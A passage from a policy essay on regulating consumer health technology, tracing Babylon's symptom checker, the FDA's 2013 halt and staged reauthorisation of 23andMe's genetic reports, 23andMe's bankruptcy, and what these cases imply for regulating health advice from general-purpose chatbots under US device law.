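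Babylon's claims for its app went well beyond the independent evidence. Its own researchers reported that the app triaged 88% of vignettes correctly, compared with 76% for doctors and 74% for nurses. After the London pilot, the company said the app had directed 40% of patients to self-care, compared with 14% for the NHS telephone line, which would have meant large savings. But the 40% included people who had only received an information leaflet. Among those the app had triaged, the share was 15.6%, close to the telephone line's.

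In June 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for GPs, which had an average pass mark of 72%. The Royal College of GPs rejected the comparison. That November Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong argued in The Lancet that the company's study gave no convincing evidence that the system could do better than doctors in any realistic situation.

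David Watkins, a cancer specialist, had meanwhile been posting examples of bad advice from the app on Twitter under a pseudonym. Critics reported that the app had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks, among other errors. When Watkins spoke out under his own name in February 2020, Babylon called him a troll. The company said that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its clinicians had found 20 genuine errors among them.

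Babylon had registered its checker as a Class I device, so no outside body had to examine it before patients used it. In December 2020, after years of complaints, the MHRA wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns. The letter became public the following March, when the app had already been in use for several years. No regulator seems to have ordered the checker off the market.

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. Less than two years later it ran out of money. In August 2023 its American business shut down and its British arm went into administration, and another company then bought most of the latter. Babylon failed because of financial losses, and the safety of its checker had little to do with it.

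### Did the audits change the products?

Schmieding and colleagues repeated the 2015 audit in 2020, using the same 45 vignettes. They included 22 checkers that gave triage advice, compared with 15 in the original. The middle two rows of the table cover only the checkers that could recommend self-care.

| Measure | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Right triage advice, median checker | 59% | 56% |
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 103 of 130 (79%) | 116 of 202 (57%) |
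| Self-care cases advised to stay at home | 58 of 127 (46%) | 88 of 193 (46%) |
| Correct diagnosis first, median checker | 36% | 46% |

The share of emergencies that the checkers missed roughly doubled, from 21% to 43%. The newer checkers sent fewer people with minor complaints to emergency care (3% compared with 18%), but they told most of those people to see a doctor instead, so the share correctly advised to stay at home did not change. If makers were responding to criticism that their tools were too cautious, they reduced unnecessary referrals to emergency care but made missed emergencies, the more dangerous mistake, more common.

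One researcher, who was not a native English speaker, typed in all the 2020 cases, which may have lowered the checkers' scores. But the vignettes had been public for five years and developers could have tuned their products to them, which makes the lack of progress on triage more striking. A separate Australian audit from 2020 also found that checkers missed more than a third of emergencies. A few checkers recognised emergencies better than laypeople judging the same cases without help, and a few were better at recognising when self-care was enough, but none did better at both.

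In 2020, only 8 of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available. Five of those eight had improved, but people choosing a checker could also pick newer products.

About a decade of audits taught researchers a great deal but, by themselves, changed little in what was on sale. Ceney and colleagues note that patients have no way of knowing whether the checker they find through a search engine is accurate. Researchers who publish a poor score cannot withdraw the product, and reviewers kept asking for independent evaluation and common standards. The EU's stricter classes let someone outside the company refuse a product. But checkers already on sale as Class I devices may stay until the end of 2028, more than thirteen years after the first audit, if their makers applied for certification in time and do not change them significantly.

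## What happened when genetic tests were sold directly to consumers?

The FDA restricted consumer genetic tests more tightly than symptom checkers, which stayed on sale through a decade of poor test results. In 2013 it told 23andMe, the best-known genetic testing company, to stop selling its health reports. It then allowed the reports back in stages, as the company produced evidence for each kind.

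A direct-to-consumer genetic test is a DNA test that a customer can buy and read without a clinician ordering it. The customer mails a saliva sample to a laboratory, which looks for variants, which are places where one person's DNA differs from another's. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA clears direct-to-consumer marketing of genetic risk tests* (2017), 23andMe's test checked more than 500,000 variants. That is a small part of the genome, which is about three billion letters long. Software compares the customer's variants with published research and reports, for example, that her risk of type 2 diabetes is above average.

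### What the tests measure

Geneticists assess a genetic test on three standards, and it can fail any of them. Analytical validity is whether the laboratory reads the variant correctly, clinical validity is whether the variant predicts disease, and clinical utility is whether the person is better off knowing the result.

In an invented example, a disease affects 1% of people without a certain variant and 2% of people with it. One person in ten carries the variant, and 10,000 people take a test that detects it perfectly. The disease will affect 20 of the 1,000 carriers and 90 of the 9,000 others. The variant doubles the risk, but 98% of the people the test flags stay healthy, and most of those who fall ill (90 of 110) were told their risk was ordinary.

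Clinical utility depends on what people can do about the result. If exercise cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would prevent five cases among the 1,000 carriers and two or three among every 1,000 non-carriers. Doctors recommend exercise to both groups anyway. The test would help only if the result led carriers to exercise when ordinary advice had not, or if some treatment were worth its side effects at a 2% risk but not at 1%.

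Many of the results sold were weaker than this. *Diet and exercise changes following direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing* (Nielsen, Carere and colleagues, 2017) examined customers of 23andMe and its rival Pathway Genomics, who received risk estimates for 25 to 29 conditions. The researchers counted a risk as elevated if it was at least 1.2 times the average, in line with both companies' reporting. For a disease with a 1% risk, that could mean two extra cases per 1,000 people. Customers received 5.6 elevated results on average, and only one person had none.

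A few variants are far more informative. Harmful variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes raise a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about 13% to between 45% and 72%, by most estimates, and greatly increase her risk of ovarian cancer. A woman who knows she carries one can have surgery or more frequent scans. Early consumer reports put results like these on the same website as results that meant almost nothing.

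### The first companies and the undercover tests

The first warning came before the best-known companies had launched. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, bought 14 tests from four websites that sold diet and lifestyle advice supposedly based on DNA. For GAO's *Nutrigenetic Testing* (2006), investigators sent in cheek swabs from a nine-month-old girl and an unrelated man of 48, and described the donors on the questionnaires as adults with various habits. (They also tried samples from a dog and a cat, which the laboratories could not process.)

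Three of the sites based their advice on the questionnaires, not the DNA. The advice was to stop smoking when investigators described the baby as a smoker, and to keep avoiding cigarettes when they described her as a non-smoker. One site recommended "personalised" supplements at about $1,200 a year, which experts judged to be much the same as multivitamins costing $35. All four sites stated that their tests did not diagnose disease, yet all 14 reports predicted a risk of conditions such as heart disease or osteoporosis.

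These tests had reached the market through a gap in device law. In 2006 the FDA treated a genetic test as a medical device only if a company sold it to laboratories as a kit. Most laboratories developed their own tests in-house, so the FDA had reviewed only about a dozen, though tests existed for nearly 1,000 conditions. The agency claimed authority over in-house tests too, but mostly used its enforcement discretion to leave them alone.

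In autumn 2007, 23andMe in California and deCODE Genetics in Iceland began selling tests for a wide range of diseases online, and Navigenics, another Californian company, soon joined them. *The lifestylisation of healthcare* (Lucivero and Prainsack, 2015) reports that in spring and summer 2008, health officials in New York and California wrote to 23andMe and Navigenics, warning them not to offer tests without the licence that genetic laboratories needed. The companies replied that the rules for clinical testing did not apply because they only meant to educate and entertain. They still took care to comply, using accredited laboratories and having licensed physicians formally order the tests. The rules the states enforced covered who ran and ordered a test, but did little to establish whether its predictions were any good.

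GAO later investigated again, this time looking at newer companies, one of which had won an "invention of the year" award from Time magazine. For *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), its investigators bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 per test. They sent each company two samples from each of five donors, one with the donor's true details and one with a false age, ethnicity and medical history, and compared the results for 15 diseases.

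Each donor received contradictory predictions for between 9 and 12 of the 15 diseases. Two companies told a 48-year-old man that his risk of prostate cancer was average, a third told him it was below average, and the fourth told him it was above average. Another man, who had worn a pacemaker for 13 years to treat an irregular heartbeat, was told that he had a reduced risk of developing an irregular heartbeat. The companies could not give complete results to donors whose false profiles described them as African American or Asian, and had not made this clear before the donors paid.

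GAO said the contradictions arose partly because no two companies used the same set of variants. Even if every laboratory read its variants correctly, the companies would still disagree about the risk, which is a failure of clinical validity. The sales staff made things worse. One told a donor that an above-average result for breast cancer put her "in the high risk of pretty much getting" the disease, confusing above-average risk with a high chance of getting it.

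GAO stressed that its exercise was not a scientific study, and five donors are too few to estimate an error rate. The findings still embarrassed the FDA, which had written to 23andMe, Navigenics and deCODE in 2010 that their tests were medical devices. The trade magazine MM+M reported that Jeffrey Shuren, head of the agency's device centre, admitted at the House hearing on the findings that the FDA should have acted sooner. Several companies changed their business models after the FDA announced that health tests sold without its review were unlawful, the lawyer Gail Javitt said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Current Landscape of Consumer Genomics* (2020), but 23andMe kept selling its tests.

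### The FDA's letter to 23andMe

In July and September 2012, 23andMe asked the FDA to clear several of its reports through the 510(k) route, which requires a similar device already on the market. The agency asked for more information and treated the applications as withdrawn when the company did not provide it. Meanwhile, 23andMe expanded its list of reports and began advertising on television.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 22 November, told 23andMe to stop marketing its service immediately. It cited the company's website, which advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions and called the service a "first step in prevention". Those claims made the service a medical device, regardless of what the company said about education. More than five years after sales began, and after more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails, the agency still had no assurance that 23andMe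 had validated the test for its intended uses.

The FDA worried most about reports on BRCA and on drug response. A false positive on BRCA could lead a woman to have healthy breasts or ovaries removed, and a false negative could leave a real cancer risk unnoticed. Reports on drug response might lead customers to change their own doses. With warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors adjust through regular blood tests, too much can cause bleeding and too little can cause a clot.

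23andMe (2013) replied that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication. It stopped giving health reports to new customers but went on selling ancestry results, which were outside the FDA's remit, and existing customers could still see their reports. More than 850,000 people had used the service by early 2015, according to UNC School of Law's *23andMe gets FDA Approval to Market Genetic Test for Bloom's Syndrome*. The FDA's order applied only in the United States. Sales continued in Canada and several European countries, and in autumn 2014 the company began offering health reports from Britain.

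### How the reports came back

23andMe returned through de novo classification. The law puts any new type of device in the highest risk class, whatever its actual risk. A company can ask the FDA to move the device to a lower class, and the agency then writes "special controls", which are requirements that this device and later ones like it must meet.

| Authorisation | What customers could learn | Evidence | Main conditions |
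|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier test, February 2015 | Whether they carry a variant for Bloom syndrome | Two accuracy studies, a usability study of 295 people and a comprehension study of 302 | Explain what results mean for prospective parents and how to reach a genetics specialist |
| Disease-risk reports, April 2017 | Whether they have variants linked to any of ten conditions | Published research on each link, accuracy checks against sequencing and a comprehension study of 694 people | Not for diagnosis or for choosing treatment |
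| BRCA report, March 2018 | Whether they have any of three BRCA variants | Accuracy checks against sequencing; no new comprehension study | A clinical laboratory must confirm a result before any medical action |

The first authorisation was for a fairly safe kind of result, carrier status for Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder that stunts growth and raises the risk of cancer. A child develops it only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent, so carriers are normally healthy, and two carriers have a 25% chance of an affected child with each pregnancy. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the studies 23andMe supplied included one that tested whether randomly recruited members of the public understood the results, because a correct result is little use to someone who misreads it. FDA (2015) finalised the special controls that October, and carrier tests that meet them no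 longer need premarket review. 23andMe began sending carrier reports to customers the same month.

The 2017 reports required the FDA to consider clinical validity more closely, because a person can carry a risk variant for hereditary thrombophilia (a tendency to form blood clots) and never have a clot. 23andMe relied on published studies and did not follow its own customers to see who fell ill. More than 90% of the people in its comprehension study understood the reports, according to Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*, a consultancy's summary of the FDA file. The agency warned that false positives were still possible, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA approves first direct-to-consumer genetic risk tests* (2017). It also planned to let a company add similar reports without further review once its first had passed, according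 to RAPS (2017), a professional body for regulatory specialists. After checking the maker's methods once, the FDA would in effect rely on the special controls.

The BRCA report covers variants most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, about 2% of whom carry one of the three. More than a thousand other BRCA variants are known, so a negative result leaves most of the possible causes unchecked, particularly for women of other backgrounds. (In 2023 the FDA cleared a version that covers 44 variants.)

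According to Innolitics' *23andMe PGS Genetic Health Risk Report for BRCA1/BRCA2 (Selected Variants)*, the FDA requires BRCA reports to have more than 99% agreement with sequencing, a slower and more reliable way of reading DNA, and at least 90% comprehension of the key points. The accuracy standard can still allow more false alarms than real carriers when a variant is rare. If a test wrongly reported a variant in 1% of people who do not have it, testing 1,000 Ashkenazi women would find about 20 carriers and produce about 10 false alarms. Testing 1,000 women from a population where only one in 1,000 has the variant would produce about 10 false alarms for a single carrier. 23andMe's test exceeded the standard, with no wrong calls in the samples the company submitted, but there were only dozens or low hundreds of samples for each variant. The condition that a clinical laboratory confirm the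 result is therefore important, but it helps only people who read the report and go to a doctor.

Genetic tests for drug response remained contentious. In October 2018 the FDA warned the public about tests marketed as predicting how someone will respond to particular medicines, and in summer 2019 it contacted several companies selling them. Most of those companies removed the names of specific drugs from their reports and advertising.

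### Did the tests frighten people or change their habits?

Researchers found little sign that customers panicked, as critics had feared, or that genetic warnings got them to stop smoking or eat better, as supporters had hoped.

The best evidence on habits is *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 18 trials comparing people who received a DNA-based risk estimate with people who received another kind of estimate or none. The DNA-based estimates had no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise, drinking, use of sun protection or attendance at screening. Smokers who got a genetic result had 0.92 times the odds of quitting, but the plausible range ran from 0.63 to 1.35, so the trials could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The most hopeful result was for diet, but any improvement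 was small and just short of statistical significance.

Stewart, Wesselius and colleagues (2017) pooled studies in *Behavioural changes, sharing behaviour and psychological responses after receiving direct-to-consumer genetic test* and found that 24% of people reported a positive change in lifestyle after testing. This figure is self-reported and has no untested comparison group, so it doesn't show that testing caused the change. Someone who buys a health test may have been planning to eat better anyway. In one study that also used standard questionnaires before and after testing, fat intake and exercise did not change.

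Nielsen and colleagues' six-month study of customers fits this explanation. Of 1,002 people, 30% said their results had led them to change their diet. On average, though, participants ate only 0.11 more servings of vegetables a day, and the changes were not consistently related to their results. If people with good and bad results change equally, the genetic information probably did not cause the changes.

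Distress was also low. Stewart and colleagues found that anxiety and worry after testing were slight or absent and faded with time, although the studies' measures differed too much to be pooled. In the largest project, 97% of the 1,325 people who responded a year later scored below the level that indicates even some impact. Hollands and colleagues found no effect on depression or anxiety, but only a few of their trials measured them.

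Both reviews have weaknesses. Hollands and colleagues rated only 4 of their 18 trials at low risk of bias, and most participants were clinic patients or volunteers who had not bought a test. Stewart and colleagues included paying customers, but these were mostly white, well educated and well off. An average can also hide the few people for whom a test result is very serious.

*Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (Covolo, Rubinelli and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 23andMe customers that included 11 women who had learned from the company that they carried a BRCA variant. Three had their ovaries removed and four more planned to. One had a mastectomy and three planned one. The test was clinically useful for these women, provided the result was right. In the same study, 60% of customers with a positive result told their doctor, compared with 26% of those with a negative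 one. Customers with a negative result were most at risk of false reassurance, and they were less likely to have a doctor correct it.

Stewart and colleagues estimated that a third of all customers shared results with a health professional. The one study that compared customers with untested people found no increase in doctor's visits, laboratory tests or procedures, so the tests do not seem to have burdened health services as some doctors feared. These findings strengthened the case of people who thought the FDA had been too cautious, although researchers gathered many of them before the agency allowed the riskier reports back.

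### The way round the restriction

23andMe let customers download their raw data, a file listing the DNA letters the laboratory had read at each position. After the 2013 letter, it kept offering the download but stopped telling new customers what the data meant for their health. Apps and websites that offered this interpretation appeared almost overnight, according to Lucivero and Prainsack. On Promethease, one of the best known, a customer could upload the file, pay a few dollars and receive a report matching each variant with published studies.

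The FDA had not reviewed these services. They did not handle saliva or run a laboratory, and Javitt listed interpretation software among the things regulators could cover but mostly did not. A customer could therefore get a BRCA result from these services in 2014, when the FDA had told 23andMe not to provide one, without any of the conditions the agency later attached to the version it authorized.

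In 2018 Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, an American clinical laboratory, published a study that checked raw data from consumer genetic tests. Doctors had sent the laboratory samples taken from 49 patients whose raw data appeared to contain a worrying variant. When Ambry retested the samples with clinical methods, it found that 40% of the variants were not there. Some of the variants it did confirm were common and harmless, although a testing company or an interpretation site had labelled them as raising risk.

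Nearly all of a raw data file is right, despite the 40% figure, because most of the positions on the test are common variants that it reads well. But dangerous variants are rare, so even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than true findings, as in the BRCA arithmetic above. Customers search half a million positions for dangerous variants, which are the results most likely to be wrong. 23andMe warned them that it had not individually checked most of the raw data and that the data was unsuitable for medical use.

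The sample was small and consisted of people whose results had already worried them or their doctors. Ambry also sells confirmatory tests. Still, a clinical laboratory caught the mistake for every one of those patients, and nobody knows how many other people got the same false result and never asked a doctor.

Uploading the file also took it outside the company's privacy rules. In 2018 Californian police identified a suspect in the Golden State Killer case by uploading crime scene DNA to GEDmatch, a site where people look for relatives. They found a third cousin and worked through the family tree. GEDmatch later required users to opt in to police searches, which cut the number of people police could search from 1.4 million to about 180,000.

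### The bankruptcy

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Most customers had no reason to buy a second test, and the company had never made a sustained profit. In 2023, hackers had obtained information on about 6.9 million of its customers. Like Babylon, 23andMe failed for financial reasons and not because a regulator acted, but its most valuable asset was the genetic data of about 15 million people.

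American law gave customers little say over what happened to their genetic data. The privacy law HIPAA does not usually apply to companies that sell tests directly to the public, and the same is true of ChatGPT Health. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Customers mostly had to rely on the company's privacy policy, which allowed it to transfer their data in a sale.

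Two days before 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, California's attorney general reminded residents that they could have their data deleted and their saliva samples destroyed. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. More than two dozen states then sued, arguing that 23andMe could not sell the data without each customer's explicit consent.

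The judge reopened the bidding, and a non-profit called the TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. Its founder, Anne Wojcicki, had co-founded 23andMe and resigned as its chief executive on the day of the filing. The court approved the sale on 27 June 2025, and it closed in July. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, continue honouring deletion requests and set up a privacy advisory board.

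The data went to a buyer led by the woman who had run the company that collected it. Many customers probably preferred her to a drug company, but they had no vote on the sale. Deleting an account did not erase everything, because studies that had already used a customer's data kept it, and laboratory rules required the company and its laboratory to retain some genetic records.

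## How far do those two cases apply to general-purpose chatbots?

The FDA acted on consumer genetic tests about six years after they went on sale. Researchers exposed the weaknesses of symptom checkers in 2015, but regulators left them on the market. The outcomes differed partly because officials made different choices and partly because genetic tests were easier to regulate.

A regulator can catch up with a widely used product if its maker has made a specific, testable claim and the product doesn't change between tests. There also has to be a seller the regulator can stop, and experts have to agree on a standard of accuracy. And halting sales must not harm the public so much that officials won't do it.

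| Condition | Genetic tests | Symptom checkers | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim to test | Met: each report linked named variants to a named disease | Mostly met: they listed conditions or advised on urgency, though their terms often denied giving medical advice | Not met: they answer any question, and OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment |
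| Product stays the same | Met: the laboratory read the same positions in everyone's DNA | Mostly met: the same answers led to the same advice until the maker updated the software | Not met: one question can get different replies on the same day, and companies replace models within months |
| Seller who can be stopped | Met: 23andMe dominated the market and its laboratory had to process every sample | Partly met: the makers were known companies, but there were dozens of them | Partly met: a few large companies serve most users, but anyone can run a downloadable model |
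| Agreed standard of accuracy | Partly met: sequencing settles what the DNA says, but not how well it predicts disease | Not met: auditors disagreed about which triage advice counted as right | Not met: doctors disagree about single cases, and nobody has agreed how to score a whole conversation |
| Tolerable cost of stopping sales | Met: customers lost a health report and could still buy ancestry results | Mostly met: telephone lines and GPs offered the same service, though less conveniently | Not met for the whole product; possibly met for some kinds of health answer |

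Without an agreed standard, each developer decides for itself when its chatbot should add a warning or send someone to a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes these limits as self-imposed substitutes for regulation, which differ between companies and change over time.

### Was the FDA right to stop 23andMe?

On one reading, the halt worked, because 23andMe then produced the evidence the FDA had wanted and its reports came back in stages. Bioethicist George Annas and physician Sherman Elias defended the agency in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, they argued that it had only required companies to show that their tests did what they claimed.

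The law professor Catherine Sharkey suggests in *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (2019) that 23andMe brought the halt on itself. She notes that the company stopped communicating with the FDA for six months before the letter, although the agency seemed willing to consider the tests as moderate-risk devices.

Two months after the letter, Green and Farahany (2014) argued in *Regulation*, a comment piece in Nature, that the FDA had been too cautious and had acted on speculation about harm. Data from more than 5,000 people suggested that consumer tests did not cause distress or inappropriate treatment. In two surveys, fewer than 1% of customers had changed a prescription medicine without consulting a doctor. Some families had clearly benefited. After 25 people learned from 23andMe that they carried a dangerous BRCA variant, 30 of their relatives took a test, and 13 had it too. Green and Farahany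 also warned that a halt would stop researchers from collecting the data that could settle the question.

The Brin-Wojcicki Foundation, which bears the name of 23andMe's co-founder, had supported an unrelated project of Green's. But later reviews, which pooled work by many other researchers, also found little distress. The evidence on false reassurance is weaker. Sharkey points out that a doctor may catch a false alarm, but someone who gets a falsely reassuring result may never show it to a doctor. Green and Farahany acknowledged that the BRCA study had not looked for women in that position, and that only 32 of the 136 carriers 23andMe invited had agreed to an interview.

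The two sides also disagreed about who should decide what people may learn about themselves. Schleckser (2013), in *Physician Participation in Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, opposed rules requiring a doctor's involvement, arguing that most doctors knew too little about genetic tests to advise on them and that the Federal Trade Commission could deal with misleading advertising. Stephan Landsman and Michael Saks, whom Sharkey cites, went further and accused the medical profession of protecting its authority and income.

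People now make similar arguments about chatbots. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) praises the agency's limited regulation as good for cost, access and consumer autonomy, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* says that if OpenAI wants to play doctor, "it has to play by the rules".

I think the case for autonomy is weaker for triage by chatbot than it was for genetic tests. A genetic result usually leaves time to see a doctor, and most customers in the reassuring surveys did so before changing their treatment. Triage advice is about whether to see a doctor at all. If a chatbot tells a man with a sudden headache to lie down, he may never see the doctor who would have corrected that advice. The case for autonomy is much stronger when someone wants a consultant's letter explained or is preparing for an appointment, because a doctor is already involved.

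Making companies test their products is also compatible with respecting people's choices, because nobody can make an informed choice between two chatbots without knowing how often each one misses an emergency.

### The FDA as a regulator of information

Sharkey's main argument is that the FDA regulates both safety and health information. As a safety regulator, it guards against wrong results, misread results and harmful decisions based on either. It also regulates health information, because a company that needs permission to sell a product has to produce evidence that might not otherwise exist.

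Sharkey takes this idea from Rebecca Eisenberg's work on drugs. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer may not market it for that use. To do so, the manufacturer has to run trials, which show everyone whether the drug works for that use. FDA rules similarly led 23andMe to study whether customers understood their reports. Sharkey therefore opposed a bill that would have largely removed the FDA from regulating diagnostic information.

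A genetic test involves a saliva kit and a laboratory as well as a report, but a chatbot gives its user only information. Its health risks therefore come almost entirely from wrong statements, misunderstandings and bad decisions. The case for requiring evidence is at least as strong as it was for 23andMe, because outsiders can rarely see chatbot conversations.

However, Sharkey's mechanism depends on the company wanting to make a claim. Drug companies run trials because they want to advertise, and 23andMe did its studies because it wanted to sell disease reports. Huge numbers of people already ask ChatGPT about their health, although OpenAI does not claim that it can diagnose anything, so OpenAI has little to gain from asking permission to make that claim. To get the same effect, a regulator would have to demand evidence about how people use the product, whatever its maker says it is for.

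Regulating information also means regulating speech. Green and Farahany warned that treating genetic reports as devices could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects people's right to receive information. The conflict would probably be greater for a chatbot that writes about all kinds of subjects.

The FDA lets a genetic testing company add similar reports after a single review of its methods, and this arrangement might also work for chatbots. Nobody can check every possible chatbot answer in advance, so reviewing how the maker tests its product may be the only practical kind of premarket review. But the FDA excluded diagnostic tests from this arrangement because people often make major treatment decisions based on such a test alone. The same exclusion seems to fit a chatbot's advice to stay home with chest pain.

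### What would stopping a chatbot cost?

Health advice is harder to separate from a chatbot's other uses than health reports were from the rest of 23andMe's service, and it is a small part of what people use chatbots for. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health's share of conversations ranged from 5% in Pakistan to 12% in Brazil. Withdrawing ChatGPT because of its health advice would also have taken away about twelve other conversations for every one about health.

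A regulator could instead tell companies to stop answering certain health questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model from another company rate the safety of the replies. It rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or managing a condition as high-risk, depending on the country and the type of question, but only 8% to 12% of those about general health information. The two riskier types made up roughly a third of health conversations, or about 2% to 4% of everything the volunteers asked.

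These percentages are rough, because no clinician rated the replies and the volunteers were crowd workers, who are unlikely to be typical users. Still, a narrow restriction would clearly do much less harm than a ban. The restriction would be hard to enforce, though, since companies often can't tell whether a question is about the user's own health. It would also block acceptable answers along with the dangerous ones, and would most affect people who can't easily see a doctor, including many in these four countries.

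### Audits that go out of date

Symptom checkers changed slowly enough for researchers to repeat an audit after five years, but chatbots change much faster. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases. Scores ranged from 44% to 74%, and newer models were no better overall, as in the earlier test of 16 versions.

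The kind of mistake changed too. Every error by GPT-3.5 Turbo was too cautious. For o4-mini-high, a later model, the share was 69%, and for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode it was back up to 99%. An audit of one version therefore couldn't predict how often the next would be wrong, or in which direction. (Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so these figures mostly concern milder complaints.)

Other studies found conflicting trends. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Some of the rise may have occurred because people brought more serious questions to later models. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which covers mental health, found that newer versions generally behaved better than older ones,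 except for xAI's Grok.

Even a current audit may not test what the public uses. Researchers usually send questions through an API, a connection that lets a program query the model directly, because copying replies out of the ChatGPT website is slow. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to the same models by both routes. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 54% of replies through the API, 76% on the ordinary website and 91% in ChatGPT Health. The pattern reversed for GPT-5.4, which asked in 77% of replies through the API and 52% on the website. The medical content differed much less, but it matters a great deal whether a chatbot asks for facts that users leave out.

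Pu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health did not switch on for eight of the 50 questions, all of which were about someone else's health. They tested GPT-5.4 on the website in April 2026, and by early August it was no longer available there. The Oxford trial took about three months, so a similar trial of GPT-5.4 could have finished just as the model became unavailable.

Outsiders often can't tell when a chatbot has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies, most of which publish detailed safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in those results, and none of the seven with a public chatbot disclosed exactly which version was running it. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted outside benchmarking or could be read that way.

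This is partly a matter of choice. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Chatbot makers could offer something similar, and a regulator could require it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. Such an evaluation would protect people only if it applied to the version they were using.

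### What carries over

In both earlier cases, disclaimers protected people poorly because the products still predicted or suggested illnesses. OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT Health is unlikely to change what frightened people ask it.

The FDA's insistence on testing comprehension applies well to chatbots, because the Oxford participants often failed to use good advice. A regulator could give members of the public a fixed set of cases, such as the sudden headache, and measure what they decide to do after talking to a chatbot. The regulator wouldn't need to test everything else the chatbot can discuss.

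Users are also likely to move to unreviewed substitutes, as 23andMe's customers did with their raw data. Besides Promethease, those customers could use OpenSNP, which Sharkey describes as a site where people could publish their results and find research on their variants. Switching chatbots is easier, since it only means opening another website. If a regulator stopped one company from answering questions about symptoms, some of its users would call a doctor and others would ask a rival chatbot. The rival might be less safe, since Draelos and colleagues found that some chatbots gave unsafe answers far more often than others.

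An order covering every large company would reduce that problem, but people could still download a model and run it themselves, and no regulator could recall the copies. Pressure on sellers did sometimes push testing back towards doctors. Schleckser describes how Pathway Genomics and Navigenics began requiring a physician's order after the FDA threatened action. Those companies could send customers to a doctor because a genetic test can wait, but many people use a chatbot because they can't get an appointment.

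## Can medical device law reach a general-purpose chatbot?

Device law applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot, or one of its functions, is a medical device, and that depends mainly on its intended use. 23andMe's intended use was clear because it advertised its disease reports. OpenAI has avoided such claims, so a regulator would need other evidence of ChatGPT's intended use. American law accepts more kinds of evidence than British or EU law, but the FDA has not said whether it would use them against a chatbot.

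### How US law decides what a product is for

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that this definition includes AI software, although the FDA does not typically regulate tools for tasks like scheduling and billing.

The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use by the maker's "objective intent", meaning the intent shown by its conduct, whatever it privately had in mind. Officials can consider the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Those circumstances can include the maker knowing that people use the product for a purpose it has neither labelled nor advertised.

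A disclaimer therefore does not settle whether a product is a medical device. In 1992 a federal court in Puerto Rico ruled that surgeons' gloves were devices even though their manufacturer denied that it meant them for medical procedures. The manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use. The judge wrote that it was "not enough for the manufacturer to merely say" it had no such intention.

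The FDA cited this case and many others when it finalised the current rule in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. Courts had treated synthetic marijuana as a drug although its sellers labelled it "not for human consumption", and the active ingredient of Viagra as a drug although a website sold it "for research only". The agency also gave examples of how a product's design or name can be evidence of its intended use. A stent might have the right dimensions for a use its maker doesn't mention, and a name like "CardioCalm" implies an effect on the heart.

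Some companies and trade groups argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of a product's intended use. The FDA rejected this because a company could then escape regulation by keeping quiet about a product's real purpose or lying about it. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices accepted the FDA's view, and the majority declined to decide.

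These precedents fit a chatbot imperfectly because most involve a physical product and a seller who was hiding its purpose. The FDA also acknowledged that claims may matter more when a product has no effect on the body. It gave the example of honey, which one court treated as a drug because its seller had promoted it as a cure for diseases. A chatbot's reply has no direct effect on the body either, but neither does a laboratory report, and the FDA regulates many diagnostic tests.

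### Does it matter that OpenAI knows?

Companies have some protection when they know that people use their products in unapproved ways. If a firm sells a stent that the FDA has cleared for bile ducts and learns that surgeons are putting it in arteries, the FDA will not conclude from that knowledge alone that the firm intends the stent for arteries. The agency generally avoids interfering with doctors' judgment about individual patients, and it doesn't want to penalise a firm for what doctors choose to do.

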